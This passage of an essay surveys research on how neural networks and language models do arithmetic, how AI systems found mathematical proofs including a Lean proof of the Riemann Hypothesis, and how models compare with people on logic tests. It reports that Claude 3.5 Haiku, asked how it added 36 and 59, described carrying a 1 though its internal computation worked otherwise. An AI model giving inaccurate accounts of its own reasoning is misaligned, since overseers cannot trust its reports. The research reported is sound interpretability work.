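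In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that this small change in architecture doesn't produce a different algorithm. They analysed 703 trained networks and found the same flat disc of midpoints in the supposed clocks as in the pizzas. They also found it in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, keeps both circles separate on a doughnut-shaped surface, but flattening this surface in the right way gives the disc. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. If so, Nanda and colleagues were right about the circles and the final scores, but the step in between looks more like averaging than rotation, and these networks differ much less than they seemed to.

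Networks that multiply on a dial also puzzled researchers, because they seemed to use nearly every possible frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent mess to a mathematical tool that suits addition but not multiplication. A better tool reveals a simple method that turns multiplication into addition. On a dial of 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which include every number from 1 to 6. Since 6 is the third power and 5 is the fifth, adding 3 and 5 shows that their product is the eighth. The powers repeat after six steps, so the eighth is the same as the second, which is 2. This is correct, because 6 times 5 is 30, which is 2 more than a multiple of 7. Slide rules use the same principle, multiplying numbers by adding their logarithms. A method can therefore look alien simply because we are describing it in the wrong terms.

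### Numbers in language models

Language models usually learn to add from general text rather than from tables of sums. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three mid-sized models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The most accurate, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, was right 98 per cent of the time. All three represented numbers on a *helix*, a shape like a spiral staircase. A number's height on the staircase gives its size, and its position round the staircase gives its place in a repeating cycle.

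The models use several cycles at once, with lengths of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on the cycle of 2, 2 on the cycle of 5, 7 on the cycle of 10 and 17 on the cycle of 100. The cycle of 2 separates odd from even, and the cycle of 10 gives the last digit. These cycles presumably come from our decimal numerals, and so indirectly from our ten fingers.

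To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model one sum and then replaced its internal representation of the first number with the helix for a different number. The model's answer shifted towards the sum for the new number, almost as much as when they copied in the new number's full representation. But they could not find the exact step that combines the two helices, and they accept that rotation may be only one of several methods working together.

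Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe addition in such models very differently, as a "bag of heuristics". They looked at individual units, or neurons, and found that about 200 in each of the relevant layers were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these follow a simple rule. When a model calculates 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the model answers 158 because that number has the highest total score. On this account, the model has neither memorised the answer nor followed a single procedure.

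The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to every total ending in 4 follows a simple rule, and it also picks out one position on the circle of 10. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found evidence for this in Llama 3.1 8B. They identified 28 neurons in one layer that help add numbers. These neurons fall into groups, and each group works on a circle of a different length.

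Feucht and colleagues also asked the model which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway round its circular representation of the twelve months. When the researchers copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The same test recovered the correct total in 63 per cent of cases where the model had answered the month question wrongly. One such question was which month comes twenty months after October, for which the total is 30. In the cases where the test recovered the total, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month.

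So a model can represent something as a circle without using that circle to calculate. The small networks learned to add by moving around a circle because they had only one task. A language model has to add in many different contexts, and it can use the same neurons for all of them.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), the best-known study of a language model doing a single sum, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. The study follows the model's *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that each respond to a recognisable property of the input or the answer.

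To add 36 and 59, the model works along two paths at the same time. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a total near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a total ending in 5. Without carrying a 1, the model combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within about five of the right answer.

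People have both abilities this method needs. We can estimate quantities, and most of us know by heart that 6 + 9 is 15. But at school we learn to add the last digits first and carry, which makes the estimate unnecessary.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced the calculation again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. The researchers explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate its training text, where people describe the schoolbook method, while its method of adding is whatever training happened to produce.

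This mismatch shows that the model has also learned the human method of carrying, at least well enough to describe it, though it didn't use that method here.

The features for 6 and 9 are also active in text that contains no explicit arithmetic problem. In one text, the model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 and 9" with one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore applies part of the same procedure wherever two quantities need adding, as someone with a concept of addition would, rather than only recognising familiar sums.

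### Carries that are not whole numbers

A pupil adding long numbers on paper works from right to left, so she knows each carry before she needs it, but a language model that answers straight away writes from left to right and has to anticipate the carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) argues that models do this by looking only one digit ahead. To write the first digit of 147 + 291, a model only needs to see that the tens, 4 and 9, add up to more than 10. But in 147 + 255 the tens add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units, two digits ahead.

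Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shape of Addition* that when Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, adds three ten-digit numbers, it represents each carry it anticipates as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so together they contribute 151, or 1.51 hundreds. A pupil would carry 1 to the hundreds column, but the model's internal state reflects something like 1.51, which the model then has to round down.

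This explains a common mistake. If the true value is 0.98, a little noise can push it past 1, and the model adds a carry that isn't there. Wen and colleagues found that errors cluster near these thresholds and that the wrong digit is usually off by one. A pupil can also forget a carry, but she is no more likely to carry a 1 by mistake when the total is 98 than when it is 51.

Some networks do learn the method people are taught in school. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier work in which a transformer with only two layers learned to add up columns and carry. So the architecture allows this method, but training doesn't always lead to it.

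### Plus and quus

All these networks seem to be adding, but they have trained on only a limited number of examples. How can we tell that they are not computing some other function that has agreed with addition so far? Saul Kripke raised a similar question about people in 1982. Barman, Naim and Asher apply it to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026).

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit quus as well as plus, but if you meant quus, you should have said 5 this time. The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125 but asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. The example resembles Goodman's grue, which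 is a puzzle about prediction, but here the question is what you meant by a word.

Having always been disposed to answer 125 doesn't establish that you meant plus. You are also disposed to make mistakes when you are tired, and you don't mean a different function every time you forget a carry. Meaning plus determines what you *should* say, which can differ from what you are disposed to say. Kripke's own answer was that a community settles which answers are correct through its practice of correcting people.

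We can at least find out which function Nanda and colleagues' small network computes, by testing it on all 12,769 pairs it accepts. Before grokking, it computed a function rather like quus, which matched addition on the training pairs but went wrong on most others. The training examples never ruled this function out, since the network already got them all right. Training eventually favoured addition because part of the procedure keeps the network's weights small, and the general method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without any pressure of this kind, the network did not grok. This pressure is an inductive bias, and a different one might have left the network with its version of quus.

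We can't test a language model on every possible sum, so one that adds hundred-digit numbers perfectly might still fail at 101 digits. Barman and colleagues report that models are almost always right on numbers as long as those in their training, but that their accuracy collapses on longer ones. They also report that six kinds of remedy changed the length at which accuracy collapsed but did not prevent the collapse. They argue that a system that had learned the rule should extend it to longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually.

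This is good evidence that the models lack a reliable general procedure, and other results support this. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, had not learned a single rule for adding numbers of different lengths. *Addition in Four Movements* also mentions models that added well but did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A.

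But a model's mistakes help to show whether it is failing to add or computing quus instead. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to a hundred digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Between 63 and 92 per cent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were of two familiar kinds. In some, the model carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. In others, it misaligned the columns. For example, shifting 555,555 one place to the left before adding 123,456 gives 5,679,006. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its tokens hold up to three digits each.

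These errors look like failed attempts at addition. A system that computed quus would give 5 every time, and there would be no reason for a calculator to improve its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer mistakes when it could run code, usually by writing a short program that added the two numbers. It would be odd for the model to write that program if it used "plus" to mean quus. The remaining errors came when the model didn't run the program or miscopied its result.

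A defender of Kripke could reply that the programming language's "+" might mean quus too. But that doubt applies equally to an accountant with a spreadsheet, so it gives no reason to think the model differs from people.

### How deep the difference goes

The networks in these studies get the same sums as people but use different methods. They average points on circles, combine an estimate with a last digit, or round a fractional carry, and each method has its own typical mistakes. The fractional carry is the closest to an unfamiliar concept, but one example was enough to explain it, so it is at most a small difference in which concepts the networks use. None of the studies found a network with a different standard of correctness, one that consistently treated some other total as the right answer to an ordinary sum.

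However, this agreement is little evidence that every mind would discover our arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on correct sums, and language models learn from text by people who mostly add correctly. A network trained on enough examples of quus would presumably learn quus. In these experiments, people had already settled the right answers, and only the method could vary.

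## Do machine proofs use different mathematical concepts?

A program that proves a new theorem has more freedom than a network that learns to add. Many different ideas might lead to a proof, and some could be ones that people would not have thought of using or do not have.

### Two proofs for one problem

In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, Venkatesh (2025) compares his own solution to a problem with one by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that searches for proofs. The problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* is the same for every large enough *n*.

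Take *a* = 2 and *b* = 7. When *n* is 7, the two terms are 135 and 823,545, and the largest number that divides both is 45. When *n* is 8, they are 263 and 5,764,803, and only 1 divides both, so this pair seems unlikely to work. The only pair that works is *a* = *b* = 1, for which both terms are always 2.

AlphaProof works on a dial with *ab* + 1 numbers, like the dials on which the small networks added. Call this number *m*. On the dial, *ab* is one step short of a full turn, so it equals −1, and neither *a* nor *b* can share a factor with *m*. A theorem of Leonhard Euler's then says that *a* and *b*, raised to a certain power φ(*m*), both give 1. (φ(*m*) is how many of the numbers from 1 to *m* share no factor with *m*.) The rest is short:

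1. Let *n* be one less than a multiple of φ(*m*). Then *a*ⁿ times *a* is 1. But −*b* times *a* is also 1, because *ab* is −1. So *a*ⁿ is −*b*, and *a*ⁿ + *b* is 0. In the same way, *b*ⁿ + *a* is 0. So *m* divides both terms.
2. There are such values of *n* as large as you like. If the greatest common divisor eventually stops changing, *m* must divide both terms for every large *n*.
3. Now let *n* be a large multiple of φ(*m*). Then *a*ⁿ and *b*ⁿ are both 1, and the terms are 1 + *b* and 1 + *a*. So *ab* + 1 divides both *a* + 1 and *b* + 1.
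4. A number can't divide a smaller positive number, so *ab* + 1 is at most *a* + 1, which makes *b* equal to 1. By the same argument, *a* is 1.

For 2 and 7, *m* is 15 and φ(15) is 8, which is why the greatest common divisor was smaller at *n* = 8 than at *n* = 7.

Venkatesh instead considered one prime *p* at a time. If the greatest common divisor stops changing as *n* grows, then *p* divides both terms for every large *n* or for none. Venkatesh chose to look at the primes that divide *ab* + 1 after taking logarithms, of the kind that turned multiplication into addition on a dial of 7. For such a prime, steps like those above show that *a* and *b* are both −1 on its dial, so *ab* is 1. But *ab* is also −1, because *p* divides *ab* + 1, and 1 and −1 are different on a dial with an odd number of places. So no odd prime divides *ab* + 1, which must be a power of 2.

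Venkatesh ruled out every power of 2 except 2 itself by working modulo 4, that is, with remainders after division by 4. If 4 divides *ab* + 1, then one of *a* and *b* has remainder 1 and the other has remainder 3. Then 4 divides both terms when *n* is odd but not when *n* is even. With those powers ruled out, *ab* + 1 is 2, so *a* and *b* are both 1.

The two arguments have a lot in common. Working on a dial of 15 is equivalent to working on dials of 3 and 5 together, so AlphaProof in effect handles all the relevant primes at once. Venkatesh says a trained number theorist can easily move between the two arguments.

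### Why people like primes

Venkatesh replaces ordinary arithmetic with arithmetic modulo a prime by reflex. This works for many problems, so he has fewer special techniques to remember. It also lets him reuse what he learned at school, because division and logarithms work almost as usual when the modulus is prime. Division can fail for other moduli. Modulo 15, for example, 3 × 1 and 3 × 6 both equal 3, so 3 divided by 3 could be 1 or 6.

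Venkatesh argues that arithmetic modulo a prime *p* stands out to us because it suits human psychology. AlphaProof has different limits on memory and time, so there is no particular reason for its proofs to favor primes. The human habit of working modulo a prime is so strong that Venkatesh, in a first version of his proof, divided modulo *p* − 1, where division isn't always possible. He noticed the mistake only when he wrote the essay.

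Division works in arithmetic modulo a prime whoever is doing it, so any mind that wanted to divide would have a reason to notice this. How much we rely on primes is therefore probably peculiar to humans, but the concept itself probably isn't. This is only one example, and Venkatesh doesn't know why AlphaProof chose *ab* + 1. He suggests that it may in effect have tried many numbers to see which simplified the problem.

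### Diamonds and cubes

Two equally correct descriptions of the same mathematics can call up very different pictures in people's minds. Venkatesh calls a translation between two such descriptions a *cryptomorphism*, extending the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff's term.

His simplest example is a drawing of a hexagon filled with twelve diamonds, which also looks like a stack of cubes in the corner of a room. The diamonds point in three directions, and however you fill the hexagon, you always need four of each kind. This is puzzling until you see the diamonds as faces of cubes. One kind is then the tops of the cubes, and someone looking down from above always sees a two-by-two square of tops, however high each pile is. The same is true of the other two kinds, seen from the two sides.

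Carnap and the Polish logician could also translate each other's sentences. In cryptomorphism, a translation can preserve every truth and still change which truths are obvious, and therefore which questions people think to ask.

People's tools can determine which mathematical description they prefer. The mathematician Heinrich Weber, who worked around 1900, studied a family of highly symmetrical functions using three special ones, where modern textbooks use a single function called *j*. Weber calculated by hand, and his functions often have much simpler values than *j*. In one case, the value of Weber's function is a solution of *x*³ − 2*x*² + 2*x* − 2 = 0, while the equation for *j* ends in the number 653,249,011,576,832. Such large numbers hardly matter to anyone with a computer. But in 1952 a schoolteacher, Kurt Heegner, used Weber's functions to solve a famous problem of Gauss's. Mathematicians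 disregarded the proof until after Heegner's death, and Venkatesh thinks one reason may have been that Weber's style had gone out of fashion.

Venkatesh expects AI to cause changes of this kind. Concepts help people fit a long argument into a small memory, and machines can now do some of that work. He once built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single sign was positive or negative, and says he wouldn't have bothered if a machine could have found the sign. He thinks today's mathematicians and those of the near future might barely understand each other without great effort. That would still be a difference of repertoire, since people did eventually learn to read Heegner.

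### Where AI systems started differently

Erdős problem 1196, a question Paul Erdős left open, is about *primitive* sets, in which no number divides another. The primes form such a set, and so do 4, 6 and 9. The question is whether the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all numbers *a* in the set can be more than slightly above 1 when all the numbers are very large.

Specialists usually began by restating this as a question about probability. If you multiply a number's prime factors together one at a time, from smallest to largest, each product divides the next. For 84, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7, the products are 2, 4, 12 and 84. A primitive set can contain at most one of a number's products. So if you pick a whole number at random, the chances that each member of the set is among its products add up to at most 1. These chances are closely related to the terms in the sum.

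In 2026 an AI system proved, without using the probabilistic restatement, that the total is at most slightly above 1. The restatement, a good example of a cryptomorphism, had been so useful that specialists treated it as the natural way to begin.

In a second case, described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, five mathematicians found something in a program's output that they hadn't asked for. They were studying ways to shuffle a deck of cards. Suppose three cards start in the order 123. Each time you swap two cards so that the higher one comes first, you move upwards. The *Bruhat interval* between two arrangements contains both of them and every arrangement on an upward route from one to the other. For example, you can get from 213 to 321 through either 231 or 312, so this interval has four members, which form the corners of a square.

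The mathematicians wanted intervals with a large *d-invariant*, a measure of complexity. In October 2025 they ran AlphaEvolve on the problem overnight. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and keeps improving the most successful ones. It produced a program of about fifty lines. Jordan Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines if the number of cards was a power of 2. When the group analysed those lines, they found that the intervals were enormous *hypercubes*, the equivalents of squares and cubes in higher dimensions.

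The mathematicians were surprised by different things, but none of them had to learn a new concept. Ellenberg had not expected a hypercube to be there at all. Geordie Williamson was struck that the structure had been "in front of our nose" for fifty years. Nicolás Libedinsky was surprised by AlphaEvolve's written reasoning, and said that a human who thought that way would be extremely creative. Mathematicians have known about hypercubes for a long time, and people had to recognise them here because AlphaEvolve was only optimising for a high score.

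### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that a certain function, the *zeta function*, is zero only at some well-understood points and at points on a single line. The location of these zeros determines how closely the number of primes follows a smooth formula. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,627, or 129 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error for numbers up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is a million.

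Alpöge released the proof on 20 November in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It had 17,374,215 lines (Fukui, 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*) and came with a four-page note instead of a paper. It also proved a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct.

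Mathematicians are still working out how the proof works, but Fukui reports that it began with Alpöge's attempt to transfer a method of Sergei Stepanov's, which applies to an easier, related problem. Stepanov's method shows that an equation doesn't have too many solutions by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most 100 solutions.

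You can detect a repeated zero by differentiating. For example, (*x* − 3)² is zero at 3, and so is its derivative, 2(*x* − 3). But there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so the method needed a substitute for repeated zeros. The new proof finds one in long chains of *theta lifts*, an established technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested how long the chains should be.

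In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that, on a very early look, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and symmetrical functions. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's similar impression that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

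Michael Rubinstein, another number theorist, has written an unfinished 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of several AI systems. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and doesn't prove any of them outright. But it states all thirteen in the classical terms of number theory, which would be hard to do if the argument depended on concepts that people can't express.

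### A map of the proof

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador tried to measure how widely the proof ranges across mathematics. Zador used about 30,000 highly cited papers to divide mathematics into 35 fields and assigned each step of five Lean proofs to a field. The other four proofs were of a result about fluids, which OpenAI found with AI, and of three theorems that people had proved. The Riemann proof was the broadest by this measure. Its steps covered the equivalent of 12 evenly used fields, and 29 per cent of the links between steps joined different fields.

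These numbers are rough. Zador is not a mathematician and generated the map automatically. Each step was assigned to a field based on the names of its file and the results in that file, and the sorting was rougher still for two of the five proofs. Five proofs are too few to show how AI proofs differ from human ones in general. The map also can't show a new field, because its 35 fields come from human papers and even a completely alien idea would be placed in one of them.

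The map does fit what the mathematicians noticed. Zador recalls Tao saying in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. As far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. An AI system that has read the literature of every field can combine techniques that no single person has mastered, which may be enough to explain why the proof is so hard to follow.

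### What a Lean check establishes

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does the checking. Suppose you have proved that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4. The kernel lets you combine these into a proof that 12 is even, which is the step Carroll's Tortoise never took. If you instead give it a proof that 12 is a multiple of 3, it rejects the step.

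A successful check shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but you need to know a little more to trust the result. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published eight days before the Riemann proof appeared. Does the formal statement match what we mean? Does the code run without errors? Does it prove that statement, or a different one? Does it exploit a mistake in the kernel?

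The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people ran the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement, and not a version that redefined a word such as "zero". Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, assuming set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

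Checkers can also list the axioms on which a theorem depends. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only Lean's three standard axioms. One of these is a form of the axiom of choice, from which excluded middle follows, so an intuitionist need not accept the theorem as true, but she can agree that it follows from those axioms by Lean's rules. People who disagree about logic can therefore use Lean to check the same proof and see which assumptions they would reject, though this doesn't settle which logic is right.

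The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Claude's argument passed this test, but a human argument by Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, failed it. Fukui believed he had solved a well-known problem about magic squares, which asks whether nine different square numbers can fill a three-by-three grid so that every row, column and diagonal has the same total. A journal's reviewer advised him to put the argument into Lean. To do so, he had to state separately a claim his manuscript had skipped over, and he found he had no proof of it.

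If an AI system had a different standard of validity, we might expect it to keep proposing steps that the kernel rejects. Nobody has reported this, but agreement with the kernel isn't independent evidence that AI systems share our standard. Developers train programs such as AlphaProof by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, so a program that followed other rules would get no reward. People chose the rules of inference, just as they chose the right answers in the addition experiments.

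### Does a proof have to be understood?

The philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that a certificate from Lean isn't enough. They were writing in September, before Alpöge's announcement, about OpenAI's proof on fluids. They distinguish a *logical* notion of proof, as something a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, as something that gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use. In the past a proof usually met both standards, because nobody could write a very complicated correct proof without first seeing why the theorem was true, but AI can produce proofs that meet only the first. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI had supplied an answer to the problem but not yet a real solution.

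Some mathematicians were angrier about the Riemann proof. Brian Conrad told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he didn't fully understand. *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on the number theory blog Persiflage (2026), disagreed, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. The post argues that Conrad's complaint comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. It says "the work on RH can begin" now that there is a proof everyone can try to read.

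Tao treats understanding as a process that can come after a proof. He ranked three AI-assisted results from November by how "digested" they were. The most digested already had a proof people could read, the second had a paper that needed more work, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. In his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs. The last stage of digestion is to give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

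De Toffoli and Duede could accept most of this. They agree that the Lean check secures certainty, and Tao agrees that mathematicians want more than certainty. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether to call a problem solved in the meantime. It would be odd to say that the Riemann Hypothesis is still open, since we now know whether it is true. But Buzzard, whom McBurnett also quotes, was right to say soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

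The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, is a human precedent. Its proof is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Fukui notes that no referee read the whole proof, yet mathematicians use the result. The comparison isn't perfect, because somebody understood each part of the classification when they wrote it, whereas Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around his own proof.

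People have at least begun to digest the proof, and there are already public lectures on it as well as Rubinstein's guide. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne explain it. Not all AI proofs are hard to read. Ravi Vakil told Quanta Magazine that a proof from a system based on Google's Gemini was elegant enough to follow line by line. It revealed a structure that he and his colleagues had missed, and from it they saw how to prove a more general result.

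A readable account can be misleading, though. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluids doesn't match the accompanying written proof. A reader of the written proof might therefore understand an argument that Lean never checked. This is a little like Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, which described carrying a 1 when the model had done something else.

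### Long proofs and alien concepts

The Riemann proof could be hard to follow simply because it is long, rather than because it contains alien concepts. In September 2026 Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Fukui reports took eleven days and more than thirteen million lines. Yet number theorists have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s, when Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, published it in two papers that filled one issue of a journal. Most of the millions of lines must spell out things that a human author would leave to the reader.

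The Riemann proof also shrank very quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version that proves the same five theorems. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and is roughly 150 times shorter than the original. Page counts are even less reliable, since Adrien (2026) reports in *Hypothèse de Riemann* that Alpöge admitted to joking about the proof's length.

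Short proofs can be baffling too. A *group* is a mathematical structure such as the set of all rotations of a cube, and textbooks usually define it by three or four axioms. William McCune used a theorem-proving program called OTTER to show that a single, very strange axiom is enough. The proof has only about thirty lines. Venkatesh shows the first three and challenges readers to work out how each leads to the next. The program used a rule of inference that John Robinson designed for machines. Robinson pointed out in 1965 that steps in a proof are traditionally small because a person has to see at a glance that each is correct, and that this restriction doesn't apply to computers.

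You can break OTTER's steps into smaller ones that are easy to follow, so the program's standard of validity is the same as ours. But this makes the proof unmanageably long, and readers can check every step without seeing why anyone would take it. They seem to lack a concept that would explain how the steps fit together. There may be no such concept, because the program found the proof without one.

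In one sense, people can express any concept that a Lean proof could contain. The proof has to define each new concept in terms of earlier ones, which lead back to foundations that people wrote, so every concept in it has a definition in a human language, if a very technical one. But a definition might be so long that nobody could keep it in mind, or so odd that nobody could see the point of it. Edward Huntington, an American mathematician of the early twentieth century, observed that we can never learn from axioms why somebody thought a particular combination of symbols deserved a name.

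A better sign of an unfamiliar concept than length would be a definition that the Riemann proof uses repeatedly, that remains after every attempt to shorten the proof, and that number theorists can't connect with anything they know. The accounts so far describe theta lifts, Stepanov's method and other tools that people invented, in a combination that nobody had tried. Minsky's argument would lead us to expect this overlap with human ideas only for simple ones, and the model had a much easier way to find the complicated ones than inventing them independently, because it learned from human papers.

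The finished proof also leaves out how Claude found it. The Lean code shows that chains of a certain length work, but not what led Claude to propose that length. If Claude used a concept that people lack to arrive at the length, researchers would have to look for that concept inside the model.

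## Do language models draw the same inferences as people?

Nothing checks the arguments in ordinary conversation the way Lean checks a proof, so a language model can accept a bad argument about weddings or card games, as people often do. Psychologists have spent decades testing which arguments people get wrong, and researchers now give language models the same tests.

### How the tests work

A *syllogism* draws a conclusion from two premises about how groups overlap. Given that all students read and that some people who read also write essays, many people wrongly conclude that some students write essays. The readers who write essays might all be people who aren't students. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* that people are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when it concludes that some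 students are professors. Psychologists call this preference for believable conclusions *belief bias*.

The *Wason selection task* uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on its back. The correct choice is the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose the D and the 3, though nothing behind the 3 could break it. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than one person in ten gets this right. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the correct choice is to check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old.

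Other tests use a single *conditional*, or "if" sentence. Suppose that if Mary was at the wedding, Sue was there too. It follows that if Sue wasn't there, Mary wasn't either. But people often also conclude that if Sue was there, Mary was too, which is a mistake because Sue could have gone without Mary.

Tests of *modal* words, such as "might" and "must", are harder to mark because some of the correct answers are disputed. When people hear that John might clean his room or go to the lecture, many infer that he might clean his room and that he might go to the lecture. Under the standard theory of "might", this inference is invalid, because the original sentence is true even if only one of the two is possible. Some linguists think the inference is valid and the theory is wrong.

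The simplest textbook logic is also a poor standard for judging inferences with "if". It counts "if p then q" as true whenever p is false or q is true. By that rule, "If it's raining, it's not raining hard" implies "If it's raining hard, it's not raining", which is absurd. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that models mostly reject this kind of inference, as people do, so a researcher who relied on the textbook would mark them wrong.

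### Believable conclusions

Lampinen and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, and nearly a thousand people in Britain. They kept the logic of each problem fixed and changed its subject, so that the conclusion was believable, unbelievable or nonsense. Both the models and the people did well on simple comparisons. For example, when they were told to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, they usually agreed that seas are smaller than puddles.

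On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one. The models tended to be less confident about the syllogisms that people took longer to answer. On the Wason task, realistic rules generally helped both people and models. When they chose wrongly, people tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often picked a card like the F. This difference depended partly on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

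*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared four sizes of PaLM 2 with 139 people on all 64 forms of syllogism. In the 27 forms where a conclusion follows, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75 per cent of the time. In one of the hardest forms, the premises are that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. Most people conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3 per cent of answers gave the correct conclusion, that some chemists are not artists. The models also committed the fallacies that were most common among people.

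That "correct" answer assumes, as Aristotle would have, that bakers exist. Modern logicians would not assume this, and would say that nothing follows. So an answer key can itself depend on a disputed rule of logic.

In the other 37 forms, nothing follows on either convention, but the models almost never said so. People are also reluctant to give this answer, but much less so. This difference may not be stable, because Eisape and colleagues found that the problem was especially severe with their way of asking, and that another method could get the models to answer "nothing follows".

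### Where is Fido?

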